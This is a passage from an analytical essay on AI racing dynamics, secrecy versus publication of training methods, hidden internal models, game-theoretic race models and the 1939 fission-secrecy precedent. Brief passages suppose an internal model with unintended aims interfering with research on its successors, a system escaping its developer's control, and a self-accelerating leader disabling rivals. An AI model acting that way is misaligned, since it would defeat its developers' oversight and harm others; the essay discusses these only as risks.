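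This case meets the conditions better than any earlier one because Anthropic was among the leaders, delayed the training itself, gave safety as the reason, and moved people to safety work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

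Anthropic may have given up less by pausing than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training one group of models and would now use its chips for their post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them publish how it used its chips during those weeks.

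Investors didn't seem to penalise Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest model. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it first sold shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price.

Six weeks is also far short of stopping. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Another comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with a company that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of building advanced AI safely and that its rivals have only a 60 per cent chance. If the company stopped for good, the chance of a safe outcome would fall from as much as 80 per cent to 60 per cent.

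With the same figures, a shorter delay can be worthwhile. If the company has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 74 per cent (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). Suppose a delay would raise the company's own figure from 80 to 85 per cent. The delay is worthwhile as long as the company's chance of finishing first stays above 56 per cent. A longer lead lets the company wait longer before its chance of finishing first falls that low.

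Whether a company uses its lead for caution also depends on what it thinks of its rivals. If it believed they were as safe as itself, any delay that made its own system safer would be worthwhile, even if it lost the lead. A company that distrusts its rivals will give up less of its lead, and each rival may be reasoning the same way about the others.

OpenAI responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. It said these limits would keep careful laboratories from being left behind. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both companies had acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

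Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Waiting longer while OpenAI or Google was catching up would be much better evidence of caution than the first six weeks.

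## Secret progress and sudden jumps in capability

When Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public in November 2026, it made misuse less likely but its own progress harder to see. Supporters of openness think such secrecy is dangerous because improvements can pile up inside a company for months and then reach rivals, governments and the public all at once. That would leave little time to repair vulnerable software or write new rules, and a rival that suddenly found itself far behind might drop its safety work to catch up.

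AI companies can make hidden progress in three ways. A company may find a better training method and use it on chips it already has. It may have models much more capable than any it has released. Or its AI systems may speed up its research, so it advances faster than outsiders expect. Anthropic has acknowledged that the world can't see what is going on inside AI companies.

### Better methods on existing chips

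A large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, but a training method is mostly code and know-how. A company that finds a better method can use it in its next training run on every chip it owns. Outsiders have nothing to test until that run produces a model.

OpenAI's reasoning models show how much a change in training method can improve capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the figures Kaplan published that December, compares them with the older GPT-4o. After pre-training, GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text. But o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index combining many capability tests, while GPT-4o scored 127. Its successor, o3, scored 149 with hardly any improvement in text prediction. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing the method, and DeepSeek published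 one for a comparable model four months later.

### How much six months can hide

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that, because of better software, developers each year need only about a sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. It combined results from about 40 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of about 200 models. For the models that advanced the frontier, it then separated the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software.

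At that rate, a company that kept six months of progress secret could train its next model as if it had about 2.4 times (√6) as many chips.

If a secretive company's methods improved sixfold a year, they would improve about 2.4 times in six months (√6), and a gain of that size could surprise a government. The company's advantage over rivals would grow less, because they make discoveries too. If a rival's methods improved threefold a year, the company would gain an advantage of only 1.4 times in six months (√6/√3).

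*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress. Using models from 2023 to 2025, its author tracked the least computing power that any model had needed to reach each of various levels of capability. The requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels the author trusted most. At those rates, six months of progress would be equivalent to having about 4 to 8 times the computing power.

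The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI measured progress among the most capable models, while MIRI's author measured how little computing power later developers needed to match an existing result. Catching up looks especially fast if the first model to reach a level used computing power inefficiently. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that models such as Grok 3 and Llama had used huge amounts of computing power to make up for poor methods. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a result close to earlier estimates, one of which was threefold a year for pre-training alone. MIRI's author was also very unsure, forecasting about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

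Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to a jump beyond the current frontier. The catch-up figure matters for a different kind of surprise, where a company with an eighth to a quarter of the leaders' chips matches the capabilities the leaders had six months earlier.

Much of this progress is in data, which developers describe least. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or just under twofold a year. That is far below sixfold, but the experiment covered only pre-training, on a very small scale. If data matters as much in large models, a technical report like DeepSeek's, which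 details the architecture but is vague about data, leaves out most of what a rival would want to know.

### What chips don't reveal

Kaplan has given governments reason to doubt that they can avoid surprises by monitoring chips. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

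机器之心 also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate the computing power needed to train the company's models. Someone who makes that mistake will underestimate how good the company's methods are, and therefore how much it could achieve with a larger training run.

Even when a company keeps its methods secret, counting its chips gives a rough idea of how quickly it can test new ones, but not of which ones have worked. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since a company needs it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

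### Models the public hasn't seen

Kaplan's article included results for three models that Anthropic had not released. The scores are on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 181.8 |
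| Unreleased | November | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4, which was 6.9 points below the November model. The unreleased models' scores rose by 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, the gap equaled about two months of progress.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* puts the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about 5 points from late February to late September, counting each internal model from the day most employees could use it. The higher figure for November doesn't prove that the gap is growing, because the gap shrinks whenever the company releases a model. But a two-month delay hides more progress when the company is advancing faster.

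Anthropic isn't the only company whose internal models are ahead of its released ones. In November OpenAI had an unreleased model that was better than GPT-6.2 Astra at predicting the company's own code. METR has examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), so outsiders can study these models confidentially if the companies allow it.

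An internal model can be dangerous even if its developer never releases it. If it had aims its developers didn't intend, it could interfere with research on its successors. A small group with sole access to a very capable model could also gain a lot of power before anyone noticed.

Brinton argues that the delay before release intensifies the race unnecessarily, and proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests that a model should be public for at least 90 days before a company uses it to build its successor. This amends Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that wouldn't require a release. Neither Brinton nor Patel asks companies to publish their methods. But under either rule, Anthropic couldn't have limited Claude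 Mythos Preview to selected organisations while using it for its own research.

Companies can also report on internal models without releasing them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training results, including those for the unreleased model. He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind.

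### AI that speeds up one company's research

A company whose AI systems help with research can get ahead of a rival that started level with it. Suppose two companies' methods each improve sixfold a year, and then one company doubles its pace. After six months, its methods have improved 6-fold and its rival's 2.4-fold. After a year, its methods have improved 36-fold (6²) and its rival's 6-fold. Outsiders who assume that both companies are still improving at the old pace will underestimate the faster one by more each month.

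The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

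The unreleased models made a big difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

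In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility almost four months later. Epoch AI found in simulations that its benchmark method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If models reach the public two months late, detection would take four to five months.

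Critics dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling effective labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles the pace. With the extra chips included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This makes chips a more useful warning sign, because a company could not speed up as much without a visible increase in computing power.

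nostalgebraist, a blogger, offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its speed-up may be a single step with no further acceleration to come. The public evidence can't settle this, partly because of Anthropic's redactions.

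### Why a longer delay makes pacing harder

Hidden progress can also prevent companies from slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh model this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms risk a shared disaster whenever either gets ahead of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* when its own technology advances at top speed and shrink at a smaller rate *β* when its rival's does.

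Racing firms always advance at top speed, while firms that pace together advance no faster than safety knowledge does. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety knowledge, firms can sustain pacing only if the yearly risk is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds.

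Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new technology stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay, where *g* is the speed at which safety knowledge advances as a fraction of top speed, so a longer delay makes cheating more rewarding. If *g* is one half, a 12-month delay allows a six-month lead. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at top speed.

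For example, suppose a year at top speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 (*α* = 1) and divides its rival's by 2.2 (*β* = 0.8). Safety knowledge advances at half speed, and the firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year. The formulas then give the longest delay at which pacing can last:

| Yearly risk when a firm is ahead of safety | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails at any delay |
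| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% or more | Pacing can last at any delay |

At a risk of 15 per cent, shortening the delay from a year to six months would make pacing possible but not certain, because racing is an equilibrium at every delay in this version of the model. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse.

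The model assumes that a hidden system is useless and harmless until its owner deploys it. If hidden systems speed up research, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead than the model allows, so even a short delay could be a problem. But if hidden systems are also dangerous, the firm has more reason not to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside companies, who could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment. But a report on capabilities would leave out a new method that the company had tried only in small experiments, so the evaluators could also report how much computing power the method was likely to save.

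### Jumps that publication could cause

Publishing methods could also bring a sudden jump in capability. If a company discovers something equivalent to having 2.4 times the computing power, secrecy limits the gain to that company, while publication lets every developer with enough chips make the same leap, including those with the weakest safeguards. This could happen quickly, since Pan found that the new methods that entered open-source packages typically did so within about a month.

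Some discoveries also look minor until someone uses them on a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone could publish such a method without anyone realising how much it would improve large training runs.

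*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that discoveries of this kind account for most of the known gains. In its reconstruction, two changes provide 88 per cent of the efficiency improvement, measured logarithmically, at the largest scale of 2023. One was the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both, so openness has already produced large gains for everyone with enough chips. A study like this wouldn't include secret discoveries of similar importance.

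Publishing a method need not cause an immediate jump in capability, because developers still have to adapt it to their own models, which spreads the effect over time. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got its speed-up from reasoning methods most of a year after DeepSeek had published a version of them.

Some people would publish methods and rely on control of chips to prevent a dangerous leap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes this reasoning to *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which monitors watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of the published algorithms. backslashN fears that Kaplan's figures undermine the plan, because a frontier model may need far less computing power than people thought. Another forum user replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, and that the largest may have used more. Either way, the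 computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling, so monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Publishing new methods would speed up this decline.

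## How much there is to gain from being first

How much a developer will risk to get ahead depends on how much it would gain by being first. Developers would have reason to take enormous risks if the first company to build very advanced AI could permanently dominate the others. They would have less reason if rivals could catch up within months, since a company that came second would then lose only some customers. Publishing training methods helps followers catch up, so it should make being first less valuable.

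*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each speed up by paying less attention to risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both countries are more likely to speed up. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. When the advantage is smaller, a joint pause can last even if the two countries fear a catastrophe less.

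### Market leadership and domination

A company can profit from being first even if its rivals survive and its customers can still leave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several ways it can keep its early customers. Customers' questions and corrections help the company improve its model, which attracts more customers. An AI assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. A company with a better internal model can also use it to build the next one faster.

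A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. A country might gain one if its AI let it overwhelm other countries' armed forces. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that without the possibility of such an advantage, there is no race in the strict sense. Countries compete to grow richer, for example, but there is no point at which one of them wins, and those that fall behind can catch up later.

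How much risk a competitor will accept to avoid losing depends on which of the two prizes is at stake. A company that expects a rival to take 60 per cent of the market has a reason to hurry, but no reason to risk its own destruction. A government that expects to lose its independence might take that risk.

### What a winner keeps after publishing

A company that publishes an idea can't charge others much for using it. Bostrom says economists have long worried that firms will do less research if they can't profit from the results. A law or norm that made every AI developer publish might therefore slow the field. But it would save developers from repeating one another's work, so Bostrom can't say whether progress would be slower or faster overall.

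Bostrom thinks, however, that if a single company decided to be more open, progress would probably speed up. Its rivals could use its ideas, and they would have as much reason to invest as before because they could still hope to profit from their own secrets. One company's openness therefore does little to reduce what its rivals could gain by being first.

Even under a general rule, the inventor keeps some advantages besides its head start. It may own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company finds a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. Other companies can copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its own deposits.

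An AI developer with large data centres is in much the same position. If a new method makes models more useful, the chips that run them become more valuable, whoever invented the method. The developer also keeps its customers and the data they provide. Publishing a method removes part of the reward for inventing it, but a company can still gain a lot by buying more chips or releasing a product before its competitors do.

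### Who gains when everyone has the algorithms

If computing power limits progress, shared algorithms favour whoever owns the most chips, so Bostrom expects openness to reinforce existing wealth and power. Chips are spread across many countries, people with money can buy them, and governments can control them to some extent. A secret breakthrough is less predictable and could happen in one laboratory. He thinks a single company is more likely to gain a huge advantage from such a breakthrough than from acquiring most of the world's computing power.

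The result changes if chips are plentiful and only one more idea is needed. As in the earlier example of five ideas, a large group's chance of winning is then more than proportional to its size under secrecy, but roughly proportional under openness.

For example, imagine one company with 1,000 researchers and 100 small groups with 10 each. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, the small groups have a combined chance of about 1 per cent. If openness makes the chance proportional to size instead, their combined chance is 50 per cent. A group of 10 people is then far more likely to end up with the decisive system, though nobody can predict which group.

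Evidence from 2026, including Kaplan's comments and the leaked DeepSeek transcript, mostly suggests that chips are the bottleneck, but the bottleneck can move. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), much of America's lead rested on chips until OpenAI's o1 showed what a new reasoning method could do, and competition then shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

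### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from the prize, using the scenario in which three labs hurry through the last stage of development in 18 months. Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole project, before a lab will accept the delay.

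Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, which just covers the cost of waiting longer for the profits. A racing lab requires about 8.3 per cent:

| Reason for refusing a month's delay | Reduction in hazard required |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25% |
| The lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two | 0.5% |
| The lab might lose the prize | 7.5% |

The last figure is proportional to the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If nothing else changed, halving that share would reduce the figure to 3.75 per cent and the total to 4.5 per cent. The labs would still be much too impatient by the common rule.

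If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, close to the 6 per cent under a common rule, so the prize accounts for about 91 per cent of the difference. But this share depends on which change comes first. If the labs first took full account of the danger they created, the probability would fall to 33 per cent, and the prize would account for only 39 per cent. The two shares average 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a version where racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk.

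These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Gan chooses how strongly speed affects the prize so that the model produces this result. The calculation shows that impatience and indifference to others can't explain such a fast race by themselves, but it doesn't show that real labs would race that fast.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

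A race may continue even if there is less to gain from being first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms in a crowded field keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Suppose four equal firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 40 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 200. Even a firm certain to finish first would lose 20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200). A firm with a one-in-four chance of finishing first would lose 65 on average, but it is still better off staying in, because it would lose 80 on average if it left and the others carried on at the same risk.

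If publication cut the prize to 60, a firm that stayed in would lose 71, which is still better than leaving. The firms need a way to slow down together, or fewer of them need to race. With the original prize, winning becomes worthwhile again once the risk is below a third.

Dziuda, who helped develop the model, told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning helps explain why company leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. They also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that applies to all firms relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

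In this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, when one of three nearly equal labs slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times as much. If publishing methods makes the prize smaller, it could therefore reduce the general pressure to race but also make rivals less likely to slow down when one lab does.

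### Similar systems and early release

Openness may also make developers' systems more alike, and Choi and colleagues find that this similarity can encourage them to release too soon. In their model, two firms each have a system that may be unsafe, and each can release it immediately or test it for a period first. A firm that releases early while its rival waits keeps more than half of the market after the rival releases its own system.

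Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period for a firm with the whole market. Each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one would cost the firm 4.5 in liability. Releasing without a test therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). If testing finds every fault, the firms would make the most money if both waited to test before releasing.

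If the early firm keeps 65 per cent of the market, it has 15 percentage points more than an equal share. This matters only when both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competition. If their faults are unrelated, both are safe 64 per cent of the time, and the expected advantage is 0.096 (0.64 × 0.15). If the systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 80 per cent of the time, and the expected advantage is 0.12 (0.8 × 0.15).

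With similar systems, the advantage exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so both firms release early. With unrelated systems, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both release early, they split the market and therefore the loss, so a firm that expects its rival to release early has more reason to do the same. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

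Publication could have the opposite effect if it helped the later firm compete. If the early firm kept only 55 per cent of the market, its advantage would be worth 0.04, even with identical systems, and both firms would wait. In this example, making the systems identical raises the value of the advantage by a quarter, so publication would lower that value overall if it also cut the early firm's extra market share by more than a fifth.

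The prediction about similar systems also depends on good tests. If tests are poor, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from what happens to its rival, whose system probably has the same faults. Choi and colleagues find that firms can then release later than would maximize their joint profits. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That may be true of a faulty chatbot, but a system that had escaped its developer's control would be much harder to withdraw.

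### Which developers choose to publish

When only the winner gets a prize, the developer with the most valuable methods has the least reason to publish them. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers who care only about how far they are ahead of or behind their strongest rival. A developer that opens its model gains from outsiders' improvements, but its rivals learn from it too, so it opens the model only if it gains more than its strongest rival does.

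Suppose three developers have scores of 100, 95 and 70, and each would gain 3 points by opening its model. If the weakest does so, the leader might learn enough to gain 1 point, and the gap between them would shrink from 30 to 28, so the weakest developer opens its model. If the leader does so, the developer in second place might gain 6 points, and the leader's advantage would shrink from 5 to 2, so the leader keeps its model closed.

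This fits what companies were doing in late 2026, when most detailed accounts of training came from followers. The model leaves out safety and treats outside help as a fixed number of points, so it can't show whether the companies' choices were good for anyone else. But it suggests that voluntary publication will do little to reduce the gain from being first. That would require the leader to publish, and it won't want to while its position is worth protecting.

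Governments could try to change the leader's choice by rewarding openness. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already exempts some open models from certain duties, which lowers their developers' costs. In the example, the leader would have no reason to publish unless its benefit from openness doubled, while the weakest developer would publish even without an exemption. A uniform reward could therefore go mostly to developers who would have published anyway.

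### Whether the race is worth winning

Some critics think AI developers and governments are racing for a prize that doesn't exist. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Cities might compete to drag huge wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a better one, but this wouldn't show that the horses contain treasure. Grace argues that people who use the race to justify great risks to others must show that going fast is in their own interest.

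Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is much to gain from being first. They see no point at which the AI race ends, and they expect rivals to copy most advances quickly. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but competitors learned from its release that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. Customers can switch between models fairly easily, and the leading companies keep changing places in the rankings.

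Some countries and companies have stayed ahead in a technology for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and attribute those leads to factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. If AI comes to depend mainly on data centres and power stations, its leaders might be harder to catch than the history of algorithms suggests.

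Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on the idea that a winner could dominate the world. They suggest that this might take a very large lead in capability, because a rival only slightly behind could still defend itself. Such a lead would be hard to gain. Rivals could steal the leader's model or train their own on its answers, and a country that feared domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Others would have more reason to attack as the leader came closer to a decisive advantage.

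In the usual argument for racing, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the dangers reduce the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1. But 1 is still better than 0, so this change alone gives neither country a reason to stop. How much the winner gains matters more. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner couldn't dominate anyone, each country would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to hold back too. They are unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

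The strongest reason to expect a lasting winner is that AI might speed up its own development. If a company is six months ahead when its AI begins to make research ten times as fast, its lead then equals five years of progress at the old pace. A rival may go through the same acceleration six months later, but the leader could have used that time to disable the rival.

Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually become harder to improve and that AI will run into shortages of chips and electricity. Unless self-improvement produces exponential growth, they expect rivals to catch up soon after starting the same process. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the speed of self-improvement as an open question. More efficient algorithms could help AI find still better ones,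 but each round might bring a smaller gain.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, but that speedup is too small to settle how much a developer gains from being first. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth a year of earlier progress, which is a considerable advantage but far from enough to dominate other developers. If progress kept accelerating, publishing methods beforehand would let several developers begin accelerating at about the same time. One of them would be less likely to dominate the rest, but none would have much time to check whether its system was safe.

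### Sharing the profits instead of the methods

Developers can make winning less important without publishing anything about training. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by developers to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. Losing the race then matters less to a company, because some of the winner's money goes to causes it also values.

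Bova and colleagues show that both the leader and the follower can benefit. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 could sustain a safety level of only 0.5. If the winner must give away half its profits, and each company values money given to the chosen causes at 60 per cent of money it keeps, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. The race is then worth 0.64 to the leader, up from 0.5, and 0.32 to the follower, up from 0.1. The leader gains despite giving away half its profits because it is much more likely to survive to earn them.

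The more the companies value the causes that receive the gifts, the more a pledge of a given size reduces the pressure to race. If they thought the gifts were worthless, the clause would do nothing for safety.

A company might still hope that its rivals will sign while it keeps its own profits. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins. They find that companies have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, and would seldom want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. Signing early should also be fairly cheap, because most companies will probably never make such enormous profits.

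Making the winner pay is the harder problem. A company that had merely become very rich would still have to obey a court, but one with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore it. Rivals would know this before the race ended, so the pledge, however generous, would give them little reason to slow down.

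## Nuclear fission research, 1939 to 1945, as a precedent

In early 1939, a few physicists began to worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb might gain a decisive strategic advantage. They disagreed about whether to publish the physics behind it, and people on both sides of the debate about publishing AI training methods now cite the events that followed.

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus, a process now called nuclear fission. They published the finding almost immediately. If each split released enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, the splits would multiply in a chain reaction and release enormous energy.

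### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists correctly thought the reaction he had in mind wouldn't work.

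After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not a remote possibility if it meant they might die of it.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was likely to do the same experiments. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

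The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision, and asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard wanted to keep holding them even after the French had published. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to withhold his results too, because the Americans would know his and he wouldn't know theirs.

On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Within days, two prominent British physicists promised their support.

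Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. Weart reports that he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. His team might also lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. The French thought the secret was already out, because an American press release in February had described neutrons from uranium. Szilard explained that those were a different kind, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but Joliot-Curie didn't change his mind. The Columbia group then released its papers.

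### The governments take notice

On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission before the end of the month. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

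MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, goes further and claims, too strongly, that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. In 1939 most of these governments started only modest research into nuclear energy. Britain didn't decide to build a bomb until 1941, and the American programme didn't aim to produce one until late 1942.

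It is also unclear how long the Paris group could have delayed anyone by not publishing. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. In the six years before that, only two people had thought of one. Hahn's publication may therefore have mattered most, and it came out before Szilard had asked anyone to keep quiet.

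### American journals stop publishing

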